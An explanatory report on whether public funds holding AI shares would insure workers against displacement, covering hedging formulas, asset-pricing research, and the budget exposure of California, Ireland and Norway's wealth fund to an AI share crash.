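*A* is the amount to invest in AI shares, *W* the person's savings and *H* the value today of all their future wages. *μ* is the shares' expected return above that of a safe asset, *σ*² is the variance of their return, and *γ* measures how much the person dislikes risk. *β* is the covariance between percentage changes in *H* and the share return, divided by *σ*². It measures the percentage by which *H* tends to change when AI shares rise by 1 percent.

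The first part of the rule is what the person would hold if their wages were perfectly safe. The second part corrects for the person's job. If their wages rise and fall with AI shares, they effectively own some AI shares already, and the rule subtracts these.

Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings and future wages worth $900,000. AI shares return 4 percent a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 25 percent, and *γ* is 4, as in Chen's model. If wages are safe, the rule gives $160,000, so this person would put all their savings into AI shares and borrow to buy more. If the value of their future wages instead falls by 2 percent whenever AI shares rise by 10 percent, the shares hedge their wages, and the rule adds $180,000, for a total of $340,000. If the value of their wages rises by 2 percent when AI shares rise by 10 percent, the rule subtracts $180,000 and gives minus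 $20,000, so this person should own no AI shares and would ideally bet against them.

A copywriter whose clients are switching to chatbots is probably closer to the first case, and an electrician who wires data centres to the second. A national fund would give both the same stake. There is also a more general reason to expect wages and shares to move together. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues point out in *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* that firms that share profits with their workers also pass on part of the loss when a rival's invention overtakes them. That would make shares in the worker's own employer a poor hedge and shares in the rival a good one.

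The sign of *β* can also change over time for the same person. The copywriter's *β* would be negative in a boom that displaces writers and positive in a recession that cuts advertising budgets. The rule depends on the average over all possible outcomes, and so again on how likely each one is.

### What earlier technologies did to shares

The idea that some shares protect people against new technology predates the AI boom. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) modelled an economy in which innovation hurts existing firms and erodes the skills of older workers, while much of the gain goes to people who have not yet started their careers. They tested whether the effect was large enough to matter by comparing household consumption across generations, and the differences supported their model. Their theory could explain why "growth" shares, which are expensive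 relative to the company's assets because investors expect it to expand, earn less on average than cheap "value" shares. In the model, investors accept the lower return because growth firms gain from new technology.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018), in *Left Behind*, tested a similar theory on American data from 1933 to 2008. They measured innovation by how much a company's share price rose when it received a patent. In years when the value of new inventions jumped, growth shares tended to do better than value shares (a correlation of 0.34 over one year and 0.52 over three). Income also became more concentrated at the very top in the following years. On average, growth shares earned about 6.5 percentage points a year less than value shares, so holding them as insurance was expensive.

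Some of their other results are less encouraging for a public fund. The market as a whole tended to do badly in years of rapid innovation (a one-year correlation of −0.50). When other firms in an industry innovated, profits fell about a third as much at growth firms as at value firms. Much of the protection therefore came from losing less than others. An investor can turn this into a true hedge by buying growth shares and betting against value shares, but none of the American proposals would have the public bet against any shares.

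Kogan and colleagues also estimated that owners of listed shares receive only about a quarter of the value of new projects, while inventors and founders keep the rest. The estimate is very imprecise, but it supports Chen's point about private stakes. In their model, which is weak evidence about wages, the displaced people are mainly shareholders who missed the next big idea, and workers as a group gain from technology.

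New companies are a related problem. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, note that much of the growth in the stock market's total value comes from firms that have just entered it, and these can displace the firms investors already own. A fund that held today's AI leaders and never added newcomers would be exposed to this risk.

*Automation and the displacement of labor by capital* (Knesl, 2023) argues that each firm automates to get ahead of its rivals, but competition then passes the savings on to customers and leaves all the firms worth less. Knesl used O*NET, an American database of occupations, to estimate the share of each firm's labour that machines could displace. Firms with a high share lost value when automation technology improved, and investors earned about 4 percent a year extra for holding their shares. This counts against OpenAI's suggestion that a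 public fund should also own companies that adopt AI, since a bank that halves its office costs, for example, keeps the gain only until other banks do the same.

Zhang (2019), in *Labor-Technology Substitution*, found that firms with more routine jobs are safer than average in an ordinary market slump and earn lower returns. In Zhang's model, firms put off automating while plenty of cash is coming in, because switching would disrupt production, and automate more when business is bad. Their shares therefore hold up better in a slump partly because they can replace their workers. This suggests that a bust and the displacement of workers may arrive together, since a recession that starts with an AI crash could push firms to automate with the cheap AI left over from the boom.

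### What AI shares have done so far

Recent data on AI itself are more direct but cover less than three years. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures AI use through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. It ranks American companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. From January 2024 to April 2026, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by 0.6 percent a week, or about 37 percent a year compounded.

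If investors treated these shares as insurance, they should have accepted lower returns on them. High returns don't rule this out, because a hedge also pays off when the event it insures against becomes more likely, and AI progress repeatedly surprised investors in this period. The gap in returns was larger around the release of leading models, but it was still 0.34 percent a week with those weeks excluded. Two years of high returns are not enough to tell whether investors were receiving an insurance payoff or compensation for taking a risk.

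The same paper cites research by Tania Babina and colleagues finding that companies that invest more in AI have higher market betas, meaning that their shares move more than others when the whole market moves and would tend to fall further in a bust. It also cites a study in which the shares of firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI gained about 5 percent relative to others after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Investors apparently expected those firms to keep some of the savings, contrary to Knesl's argument, or at least to keep them for a while.

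The best evidence that AI shares rise at workers' expense comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026). Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues measured how 1,784 listed companies' shares responded to growth in the use of AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, and matched this to 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies whose shares benefited more from agents later had slower growth in job postings. For a company one standard deviation above average, growth was 2.1 percent lower over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower over nine.

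Companies might have been planning to hire less for some other reason, so the economists also looked at hiring before and after the release of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. Before the release, hiring did not differ significantly between companies with high and low exposure. Over the following six months, growth in postings was 4.7 percent lower for a company one standard deviation more exposed. The drop was concentrated in junior jobs.

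Share prices rose at the firms that then hired less, as a hedge requires. But the effect is small, and a comparison between companies cannot show whether total employment fell. Advertised wages did not decline. The shares that hedged workers in this sense were also not necessarily those of AI companies. The largest effect on hiring was in the health industry, and an AI fund would own little of that industry.

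### Technology shares and unemployment since 2000

Nobody has yet seen Chen's leap, but technology shares have crashed several times. The table combines closing prices of the Nasdaq indices with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' unemployment rate.

| Episode | Fall in technology shares | US unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–03 | 78% (March 2000 to October 2002) | Rose from 4.0% to 6.3% |
| 2007–09 | 56% (October 2007 to March 2009) | Rose from 4.7% to 10.0% |
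| 2022 | 33% over the year | Fell from 3.9% to 3.5% |
| Autumn 2026 | 13% (October peak to end of November) | Fell slightly, to 4.0% in November |

In the two deepest crashes, a public stake in technology shares would have lost value while millions of people lost their jobs. The first crash centred on technology spending, while the second began with mortgages and banks and spread to technology along with everything else. In 2022, rising interest rates cut share prices while employers kept hiring, so households would have lost payouts when most of them could bear it.

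In both deep crashes, unemployment peaked seven or eight months after shares hit bottom. The Nasdaq had begun to recover by then, but in June 2003 it was still 68 percent below its peak, and in October 2009 it was still 28 percent below. A fund that based its payouts on its average value over past years would have paid out more than current prices justified, which would have helped workers.

Two crashes with recessions in about 26 years suggest a yearly chance of around 8 percent. If the chance of Chen's leap is 1 percent, a bust is about eight times as likely. That is below the break-even ratio of 17 for the average household, which loses 10 percent of its consumption, but far above the 1.3 for a laid-off worker, who loses 40 percent. On these numbers, AI shares insure the average household but not the laid-off worker. If the chance of the leap is only 0.2 percent, they insure neither. Two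 events are far too few for a reliable estimate, though, and the economy's dependence on AI spending may have made a bust more likely than this record suggests, or more severe than either crash.

### When AI works and shares still fall

AI shares could also disappoint after AI has succeeded. The best-known version of this argument is a piece of fiction, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imaginary memo from June 2028 that the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the scenario, in which companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, leading to more layoffs. The laid-off workers stop spending and fall behind on their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans after losing customers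 who can now build their own programs. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38 percent.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed the essay for that week's dip in the market. IBM's shares fell nearly 13 percent and those of KKR, an investment firm, fell 9 percent, according to Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Fear of AI succeeding can push shares down as well as up, though other factors may also have moved these prices.

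The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the scenario gets basic economics wrong. If AI lowers costs, prices fall and people can afford more, while the owners of AI spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. Total demand would collapse only if wages disappeared and the owners spent almost nothing. Citadel also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would take so much computing power that the price of computing would rise until some human workers were cheaper. Linas objects that the scenario would require the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has.

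Some of Citadel's evidence is out of date. It cited stable daily use of AI at work and an 11 percent rise in job advertisements for software engineers. Since then, agents' share of AI use on OpenRouter has risen from 30 percent in January 2026 to 77 percent in September, in the data used by Borri and colleagues. The firms most exposed to agents are now advertising fewer jobs. But unemployment is still low, and there is no sign yet of the spiral that Citrini described.

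Others defended a milder version of the scenario by pointing to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Lichtenberg reports that analysts at the Bank of America Institute saw profits rising relative to wages again in early 2026. This is a good argument that workers can lose from technological progress for a long time, but it is a weak objection to AI shares, which are the right asset to own if profits grow at the expense of wages.

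How many jobs cheap AI destroys depends partly on how much more people buy when prices fall. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 percent of a human wage. It rose by 9.2 points when AI cost the same as a human, because firms then had no savings to expand with. If real firms behave this way, the price competition that ruins AI companies' profits would also limit job losses when those profits collapse, though the simulation is too simple to estimate by how much.

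The break-even rule can also cover the case where AI displaces workers without generating profits. Suppose the household loses 25 percent of its consumption, as in Chen's leap, while payouts fall by Citrini's 38 percent. An extra dollar is worth the same in both cases, so the break-even ratio depends only on the payouts and is 2.2 divided by 0.38, or 5.8. Even without an investment bust, the stake would stop insuring the household if AI were about six times as likely to displace workers without profits as with them.

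That calculation assumes the fund falls as far as the S&P 500. In Citrini's scenario, however, the output that no longer reaches consumers still benefits the owners of computing power. A fund that owned mainly chips and data centres might hold its value while the broad index fell. If competition drove down the price of AI instead, the same fund would do worse than a broad one.

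## California and Ireland: taxing a technology boom

California and Ireland already receive a public share of technology's returns without owning any of the companies. California taxes what investors and employees make on shares, and Ireland taxes the profits that American multinationals report there. California's revenue has fallen sharply twice since 2000, along with technology shares. Ireland's current windfall has not been through a crash, but after the 2008 crash the country put most of an earlier savings fund into failing banks.

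### How share prices reach California's budget

California plans to spend about $250 billion this year from its General Fund, which pays for schools, health care and most other state services, according to *Proposition 2* (2026) in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide. Most of the money comes from income tax. The richest 1 percent of residents pay nearly half of that tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025), and their incomes depend heavily on shares.

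They may earn capital gains, the profit from selling an asset for more than it cost. Or their employer may pay them partly in stock options, which let them buy the company's shares at a fixed price. *California's Fiscal Outlook* (2001), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, gives the example of an employee with an option to buy 1,000 shares at $10 each. With the most heavily taxed type of option, if the employee uses it when the shares trade at $30, the $20,000 difference counts as ordinary income, even if the employee keeps the shares.

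Taxing gains makes revenue swing more than share prices do. If a share price falls 53 percent, from $30 to $14.10, the taxable gain on an option to buy 1,000 shares at $10 each falls about 80 percent, from $20,000 to $4,100. At $10 or less, there is no gain to tax. Investors add to the swings by choosing when to sell. In 2000 an unusually large number sold to lock in their profits, which raised that year's revenue and left fewer gains to tax later.

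### Two collapses in revenue

California's tax revenue from capital gains and options rose from about $2 billion in 1995–96 to $17 billion in 2000–01, then fell to about $5 billion in 2002–03, as Williams and Vasché (2005) showed in *Revenue Volatility In California*. The $12 billion loss equalled about 15 percent of General Fund revenue at the peak. The state went from a $12 billion surplus in 2000 to a $23.5 billion deficit two years later, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal.

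Students and future taxpayers bore part of the loss. In 2003 the state raised community college fees from $11 to $18 a unit, when many laid-off workers might have wanted to retrain. In March 2004, voters let the state borrow up to $15 billion to cover past deficits.

Even well into the crash, the state's analysts underestimated how far revenue would fall. In November 2001 they expected taxes on capital gains and stock options to bring in about $7 billion that fiscal year, and expected income from these sources to grow by 15 percent in both 2002 and 2003. Revenue from these taxes fell to $5 billion instead.

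Williams and Vasché also estimated what would have happened if California had never taxed capital gains and options. From 1991–92 to 2003–04, the standard deviation of yearly revenue growth, a measure of how much it varied, would have been 4.9 percent instead of 9.4 percent. But revenue would have grown much less, because even after the crash these were among the state's fastest-growing revenue sources. Local property taxes did better on both growth and stability over the full 24 years of the study, growing by 7.5 percent a year with a standard deviation of 3.5 percent. One reason is that California limits how fast a home's taxable value can rise until the owner sells, so the tax follows prices slowly.

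The pattern returned in 2022, when the Nasdaq lost a third of its value. Capital gains fell from 11.6 percent of Californians' personal income in 2021 to 5.2 percent in 2022, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *California’s flawed budgeting causes routine deficits*. A surplus of $97.5 billion in 2022 became an estimated deficit of $56 billion over two years, CalMatters (2025) reported. This time employers kept hiring, so the state did not also face a wave of unemployment.

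California lawmakers had to settle the budget for the year beginning in July 2023 before most people had filed the returns that would show how much revenue had fallen. Natural disasters had delayed that year's tax deadline to November for more than 99 percent of taxpayers, according to the California Department of Finance.

### A reserve that fills in booms

California first wrote a reserve into its constitution in 2004. From 2007 the state was supposed to save 3 percent of its revenue every year, regardless of how the economy was doing. It made one deposit before the recession began, and officials then suspended the rest, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Proposes to Harness Revenue Volatility to Rebuild Rainy-Day Funds* (2014).

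Voters approved a better rule in 2014, known as Proposition 2. The state sets aside 1.5 percent of General Fund revenue each year, plus any capital-gains tax above 8 percent of General Fund taxes. Half of this goes into the reserve and half pays down debts such as unfunded pensions. Leaving out an adjustment for money that the constitution guarantees to schools, the yearly deposit is

*D* = ½ [0.015*R* + max(0, *G* − 0.08*T*)]

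*R* is General Fund revenue, *T* is the part of it that comes from taxes, and *G* is the revenue from taxes on capital gains. The "max" makes the second term zero when *G* is less than 8 percent of *T*. The state also recalculates each deposit in the following two years, as better figures come in. A national fund could use the same correction if it had to set payments before its value was known.

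Deposits into California's rainy day fund stop once it reaches 10 percent of General Fund taxes, and the state must spend the money it would otherwise have deposited on infrastructure. The fund reached this cap in 2022–23 and 2023–24, according to the California Budget Center's *California’s Rainy Day Fund and Other Budget Reserves*, before the state drew it down to cover shortfalls.

In November 2026 voters approved a stronger version, also called Proposition 2, as Yu (2026) reported in *Prop. 2*. The California Legislature's *Save for California's Future Act* (2026) put the change on the ballot. Capital-gains tax above 10 percent of General Fund taxes will count one and a half times from 2027–28, and the cap will double to 20 percent. The table shows the yearly deposits for a budget with $250 billion of tax revenue. It again ignores the schools' share, which would make the deposits smaller.

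| Capital-gains tax as a share of General Fund taxes | Deposit under the 2014 rule | Deposit under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 12% | $6.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 16% | $11.9 billion | $15.6 billion |

The reserve is still small compared with the losses it may have to cover. According to the voter guide, revenue losses over a few years in a bad recession or market crash can add up to half or more of a year's revenue, or about $125 billion today. California has about $20 billion in reserves that it can use for any public programme. A full reserve under the new cap would hold about $50 billion. If the state saved $8.1 billion a year, it would need nearly four more boom years to fill it.

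The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the 2014 rule would cover about 30 percent of funding shortfalls. Raising the cap to 50 percent of taxes by 2055 and saving all the excess capital-gains revenue would cover about 75 percent. The office does not think the reserve has to match the entire revenue loss. Its *Budget Reserves Overview* (2024) notes that the state can also shift costs and draw on other reserves.

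The formula also misses some boom revenue because it counts taxes on capital gains but not on options and other share-based pay. The governor can declare a "budget emergency", which allows withdrawals, whenever the state cannot afford to match its highest spending level of the past three budgets, even if there is no recession. The governor's plan of May 2026 relied on $20 billion of reserves even though income tax revenue had grown by nearly 50 percent in three years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Opponents of the new Proposition 2 wrote in the voter guide that lawmakers voted to suspend more than $5 billion of required deposits within 24 hours of putting the measure on the ballot.

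### What California stands to lose if AI shares crash

*The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published in November by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, described the AI boom as an apparent speculative bubble. The Nasdaq-100 had risen more than 150 percent since late 2022. Income tax revenue had grown at twice its normal rate for three fiscal years, driven by high earners' investment gains and stock pay. CalTax's *Revenue Now $25 Billion Ahead of January Budget Proposal’s Projections* (2026) reported that in May the office had raised its forecast for the state's three largest taxes to a total of $25 billion above the governor's January figure for fiscal years 2024-25 through 2026-27.

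Little of this money will be available in a crash. The state put $6.4 billion into a temporary account but plans to withdraw it in 2027–28, so the *2026-27 Budget Overview of Spending Plan* (2026) doesn't count it as a reserve.

Even without a crash, the analysts forecast a state deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28 and $15 billion a year from 2028–29 (Yu, 2026, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). If shares crash during 2027, the yearly deficit would reach $35 billion, about 14 percent of current spending. Gabe Petek, who heads the office, said that closing even the $15 billion gap would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20. The alternative would be a new tax bigger than the existing tax of 10 to 12 percent on top earners. Voters had just made the existing tax permanent, which keeps the budget dependent on high incomes, and so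 on share prices, for longer.

One of the analysts' remedies needs no new law. They deliberately forecast less revenue than recent collections suggest and advise lawmakers to budget on the lower figure. The state can save the difference if the boom continues, and it will have made fewer promises it cannot keep if the boom ends. But schools and clinics then wait longer for money that may well arrive.

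### Ireland's dependence on a few companies

Ireland is exposed through its corporation tax, which raised €29.4 billion in the first 11 months of 2025. The Oireachtas (Irish parliament) paper *Forecasting corporation tax revenue in Ireland* (2026) explains that large American technology companies have moved intellectual property, such as patents and software rights, to Irish subsidiaries. This lets Ireland tax profits from sales in other countries. Rising pharmaceutical exports to the United States have also added to the revenue.

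Two technology companies and a pharmaceutical group have been Ireland's three largest taxpayers every year since 2017, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog. The council now warns that Ireland relies on "a few highly profitable products and services" (quoted in The Irish Times, *There is little indication we have a plan for what to do*).

The Department of Finance estimates how much of the tax is a windfall by asking what Ireland would have collected if corporation tax had grown in line with the domestic economy since 2014:

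*W* = *C* − *C*₀ × *Y*/*Y*₀

*C* is this year's corporation tax, *Y* is this year's national income adjusted for the distorting effects of multinationals, and *C*₀ and *Y*₀ are the same figures for 2014. If corporation tax has risen from €5 billion to €30 billion since 2014 while national income has doubled, the windfall is €20 billion.

That is also the department's actual forecast for 2026, according to The Currency's *Budget 2027 and the best laid plans*. Without the windfall, Ireland's surplus of about €9 billion would become a deficit of €11 billion, based on figures in the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Pre Budget 2027 Statement* (2026). That underlying deficit would reach about €21 billion by 2030.

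The Currency argues that the formula is out of date because the multinationals have since added staff, factories and data centres in Ireland, which makes them less likely to leave. This is a fair point about relocation, but a company can stay in Ireland and still lose its profits. A better reason to think the tax might survive a fall in AI shares is that it depends on profits rather than share prices, and companies such as Microsoft and Apple earn most of their money outside AI. The tax also arrives late, so a bust would take time to show up fully in Irish revenue. Under a new global minimum tax of 15 percent, for example, Apple owes Ireland another €1.2 billion for the past year but does not have to pay until February 2027.

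In July 2026 Ireland's Department of Finance estimated that if an AI-related correction lowered American share prices by 10 percent, spending in Ireland's domestic economy would fall by 1.6 percent. A 20 percent drop would cut it by 3.3 percent. Households would lose wealth, borrowing would become harder, and multinationals would invest less and employ fewer people. These estimates do not cover lost tax revenue. A separate scenario assumes that corporation tax revenue falls back to its 2020 level of €11.8 billion. The deficit would then approach €30 billion by 2030 (Bloomberg Tax, *Ireland Warns of Large Deficit if Corporate Tax Receipts Shrink*, 2025), or roughly €5,500 per resident.

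These losses could easily happen at the same time, because the same companies pay the tax and employ the workers. If they cut jobs in Ireland after an AI bust, the government would have to support more people with less money. It therefore faces wrong-way risk even without owning shares in the companies.

### What happened to Ireland's savings

Ireland had saved for the future before. From 2001 the government put 1 percent of national income each year into the National Pensions Reserve Fund, which invested around the world to help pay pensions from 2025. The law barred withdrawals until then.

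That rule failed in the financial crisis. The fund lost about 30 percent on its investments in 2008, as Ireland's banks were collapsing and its property boom was ending. Tax revenue fell by about a third between 2007 and 2010. In 2009 parliament changed the law so that the finance minister could direct the fund to invest in Irish banks. The fund put €3.5 billion each into Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland that year, and had put in a total of €20.7 billion by the end of 2011.

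The state recovered most of its money from these two banks, but it did not sell its last shares in Allied Irish Banks until 2025. During the slump, it cut welfare payments and public workers' pay. Letting the banks fail might have hurt households even more, so rescuing them was not clearly a mistake. But a fund that had invested around the world ended up with most of its money in two Irish banks, whose fortunes depended on the same economy as citizens' jobs.

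In 2024 Ireland created two funds. One of them, the Future Ireland Fund, receives 0.8 percent of GDP a year (currently about €5 billion) until 2035 to help pay for future costs such as those of an ageing population. The government cannot withdraw anything until 2041, but in a serious downturn it can reduce its contributions with parliament's approval. This frees some cash without drawing on the existing savings.

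The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund is closer to a stabilisation fund. It started with €2 billion and receives another €2 billion a year from 2025 to 2030, for a planned total of €14 billion. If the economy or public finances deteriorate significantly, the government can take out up to a quarter of the fund in a year to keep construction projects going. A quarter of the full fund would be €3.5 billion, less than a fifth of the windfall tax Ireland now collects each year. The money would protect construction jobs but would not directly replace anyone's lost wages.

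Unlike California's deposits, neither contribution depends on the size of the windfall. If corporation tax brings in an extra €5 billion, the government can spend all of it. The planned contributions of about €7 billion a year also exceed some of the surpluses Ireland expects. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's figures imply a surplus of only €1.4 billion in 2029. Its *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) criticises the government for planning to borrow part of the contributions while spending most of its corporation tax. The government would still owe the borrowed money after a crash.

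### Taxing compared with owning

A tax does not require the government to choose companies, and it also covers companies founded later. Sun Microsystems was among California's leading technology companies in 2000. Its shares had fallen 79 percent by October 2001, and Oracle bought it in 2010. A public fund that had kept its Sun shares would have taken the loss, while California kept taxing the people who made money from later companies.

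Taxes can also reach founders' and employees' stakes, which are very important in Chen's model, and can raise cash from the success of companies that pay no dividends. If an employee of a loss-making AI company makes $20,000 on an option and pays tax at 10 percent, the state receives $2,000. The fund that Sanders proposes would have to sell shares to get cash from its stake in the same company.

The public already has this exposure through ordinary taxes, so adding a technology tax would increase its losses in a bust, as adding shares would. Revenue from taxes on gains can fall faster than share prices, as it did in 2022, and may recover more slowly. An investor who loses $10,000 in a crash and makes $10,000 in the recovery can use the loss to offset the gain and pay no tax on it, while a fund that held the same shares throughout would have recovered completely. Early in the 2001 downturn,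 California's analysts expected revenue from gains and options to stay well below its peak until at least 2006–07.

Location also matters more for a tax than for a shareholding. Ireland collects tax only while the multinationals report profits there, whereas a shareholder in Apple benefits wherever Apple earns its money. California depends on rich residents who could move to another state. A US federal tax on AI would be harder to avoid than either California's or Ireland's taxes.

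The best argument for taxing is that a government can save boom money without selling a huge shareholding. Private investors sell their shares at boom prices, and the state receives its part in cash. How much this helps depends on the rule for saving it. If California's 2014 formula had existed in 2000–01 and had covered options as well as capital gains, the state would have put about $6 billion into its reserve that year, and the cap would have stopped it from holding more than about $8 billion. By 2002–03, annual revenue from these sources was $12 billion below the peak, so even a full reserve would not have covered one year's loss. Saving all revenue from these sources above the 8 percent threshold, with no cap, would have put away about $11 billion in the peak year alone.

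Voters would have had to accept $11 billion less for schools, health care and debt repayment in a year when the state seemed rich. Politicians find that hard to ask for, and Ireland's pension fund shows that they can also redirect savings after building them up. If Ireland's new funds buy shares around the world, they will own stakes in many of the American technology companies that already pay Irish taxes, so a technology crash would shrink both the revenue and the savings.

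## Norway: a world portfolio and a spending rule

Ireland's pension savings ended up invested in the same troubled economy its taxpayers depended on. Norway tries to prevent this by investing its oil money in foreign shares and bonds and limiting how much of it the government spends each year. Its sovereign wealth fund is the largest in the world and pays for about a quarter of the national budget. The fund has kept paying through every market fall so far, though new oil money and a weak currency have often helped.

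### From oil revenue to the budget

The Norwegian state pays its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. The first deposit, in 1996, was about 2 billion kroner. By the end of June 2026 the fund held 22,683 billion kroner (about $2.4 trillion), with 72.1 percent in shares, 25.8 percent in bonds and the rest in property and renewable energy, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026). The long-term target for shares is 70 percent.

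The government withdraws money from the fund to cover the gap between its spending and its other revenue. Over time, these withdrawals should not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation. Norway estimated this return at 4 percent when it adopted the rule in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent starting with the 2018 budget. If the estimate is right, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely.

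The 3 percent is a long-run guideline. The government may spend more in a slump, and after a large fall in the fund's value it should cut spending gradually over several years, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* explains. To leave room for this, it has to spend less than 3 percent in good and normal years. The ministry has estimated that spending 2.7 percent in normal times would bring the average to about 3 percent over time.

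The rule also lets payments from the fund rise automatically in a recession, without anyone having to declare an emergency. It applies to the "structural" deficit, which leaves out the effect of booms and recessions on taxes and unemployment benefits. Suppose the government normally spends 2,200 billion kroner, collects 1,600 billion and takes the other 600 billion from the fund. If a recession cuts tax revenue by 50 billion and raises unemployment benefits by 10 billion, the fund pays 660 billion, but the ministry still counts only 600 billion against the 3 percent.

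### Three downturns

Norway has used this flexibility twice. In 2008 the fund lost 23 percent on its investments. The following spring, the government planned to spend about 130 billion kroner from the fund, roughly 40 billion more than 4 percent of the fund's value. The economy held up better than ministers had feared, and spending was closer to 4 percent. In the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020, registered unemployment rose above 10 percent and oil prices collapsed. That year the government took out 298 billion kroner more than it paid in. Share prices recovered within months, so the fund still ended the year larger.

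In 2022 shares and bonds both fell and the fund lost 14 percent, but Norway's income rose sharply because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices. Unemployment was low, so the government had little need for extra money. The table shows what changed the fund's value each year, in billions of kroner. The 2026 figures come from Norges Bank Investment Management and EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026).

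| Period | Investment return | Effect of exchange rates | Net deposits by the government | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −633 | +506 | +384 | 2,275 |
| 2009 | +613 | −418 | +169 | 2,640 |
| 2020 | +1,070 | +58 | −298 | 10,914 |
| 2022 | −1,637 | +642 | +1,090 | 12,429 |
| January–June 2026 | +1,753 | −427 | +89 | 22,683 |
| July–September 2026 | −278 | −472 | +80 | 22,013 |

The fund grew in kroner terms in both 2008 and 2022 despite its losses. The record so far shows that the rule can handle a short crash, or a long one that coincides with high oil and gas income. Norway has never had to apply the rule to a fund that fell and did not recover.

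The budget also depends much more on the fund than it used to. In the 2026 budget, the government planned to spend 579 billion kroner from the fund, or 26.8 percent of all spending. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported that the proposal for 2027 is 608.4 billion.

### What an AI crash would do to the fund

Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, publishes yearly estimates of how much the fund could lose in extreme but plausible circumstances. The 2024 edition of its *Stress testing* included an "AI correction" scenario that cut the fund's value by 18 percent. The 2025 edition used a harsher version of the scenario, and the loss rose to 35 percent.

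In the 2024 version, regulation, technical setbacks or shortages prevent AI investments from making a profit. Investors go back to their pre-boom growth forecasts and demand a higher return for owning shares. In the 2025 version, AI spending fails to raise productivity. Losses then spread because people who feel poorer spend less and companies struggle to borrow. By 2025, AI companies made up more of the market and were spending much more on data centres, so the same disappointment does more damage in this version.

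A simple formula shows why share prices can fall so far:

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

*P* is the share price, *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the yearly return that investors demand and *g* is the yearly dividend growth they expect. If a share will pay $3 next year, and investors want a 6 percent return and expect 3 percent growth, it is worth $100. If they come to want 8 percent and expect only 2 percent growth, it is worth $50, even though next year's dividend is still $3. The fund's analysts use a more detailed version. They change expected dividend growth, the extra return demanded on shares, inflation and interest rates, and calculate how each change affects the fund's holdings.

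The table gives the results for both years. The last column applies the same losses to a simpler fund with half its money in shares and half in bonds.

| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Norway's fund | Half shares, half bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI correction | −29% | +9% | −18% | −10% |
| 2024: Debt crisis | −48% | −18% | −40% | −33% |
| 2024: Fragmented world | −47% | −4% | −35% | −25.5% |
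| 2025: AI correction | −53% | +10% | −35% | −21.5% |
| 2025: Fragmented world | −49% | −5% | −37% | −27% |
| 2025: Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% | −27% |
| 2025: Extreme weather | −24% | −10% | −20% | −17% |

These are deliberately bad outcomes, and the analysts attach no probabilities to them. The 2025 AI correction scenario is worse than any crisis since 1997. When the analysts applied the market movements of past crises to the fund's end-2025 portfolio, it lost 29.8 percent in the 2008 crash, 13.3 percent at the start of the pandemic and 19.8 percent during the rate rises of 2022.

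Bonds gain in the AI correction because the analysts assume that central banks cut interest rates. Existing bonds then become more valuable, since they still pay the old, higher rate. A ten-year bond that pays 4 percent a year gains about 9 percent if market rates fall to 3 percent and loses about 15 percent if they rise to 6 percent.

Rates would probably not fall in the other three scenarios for 2025. If the world splits into rival trading blocs, tariffs keep inflation high. In the regional debt crisis, investors demand higher interest from governments they no longer trust to manage their debts. In the extreme weather scenario, crop failures push up food prices. In all three, investors want a higher return on bonds, and weaker growth hurts shares.

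Milder versions of this happen regularly. The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026) reported that the fund's bonds lost 3.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026 while its shares gained 0.5 percent. An older example is the reserve fund that Norway set up in 1904. It held British, French and German government bonds, which investors then considered about as safe as possible. The First World War followed, and the state closed the fund in 1925 after it had lost much of its value.

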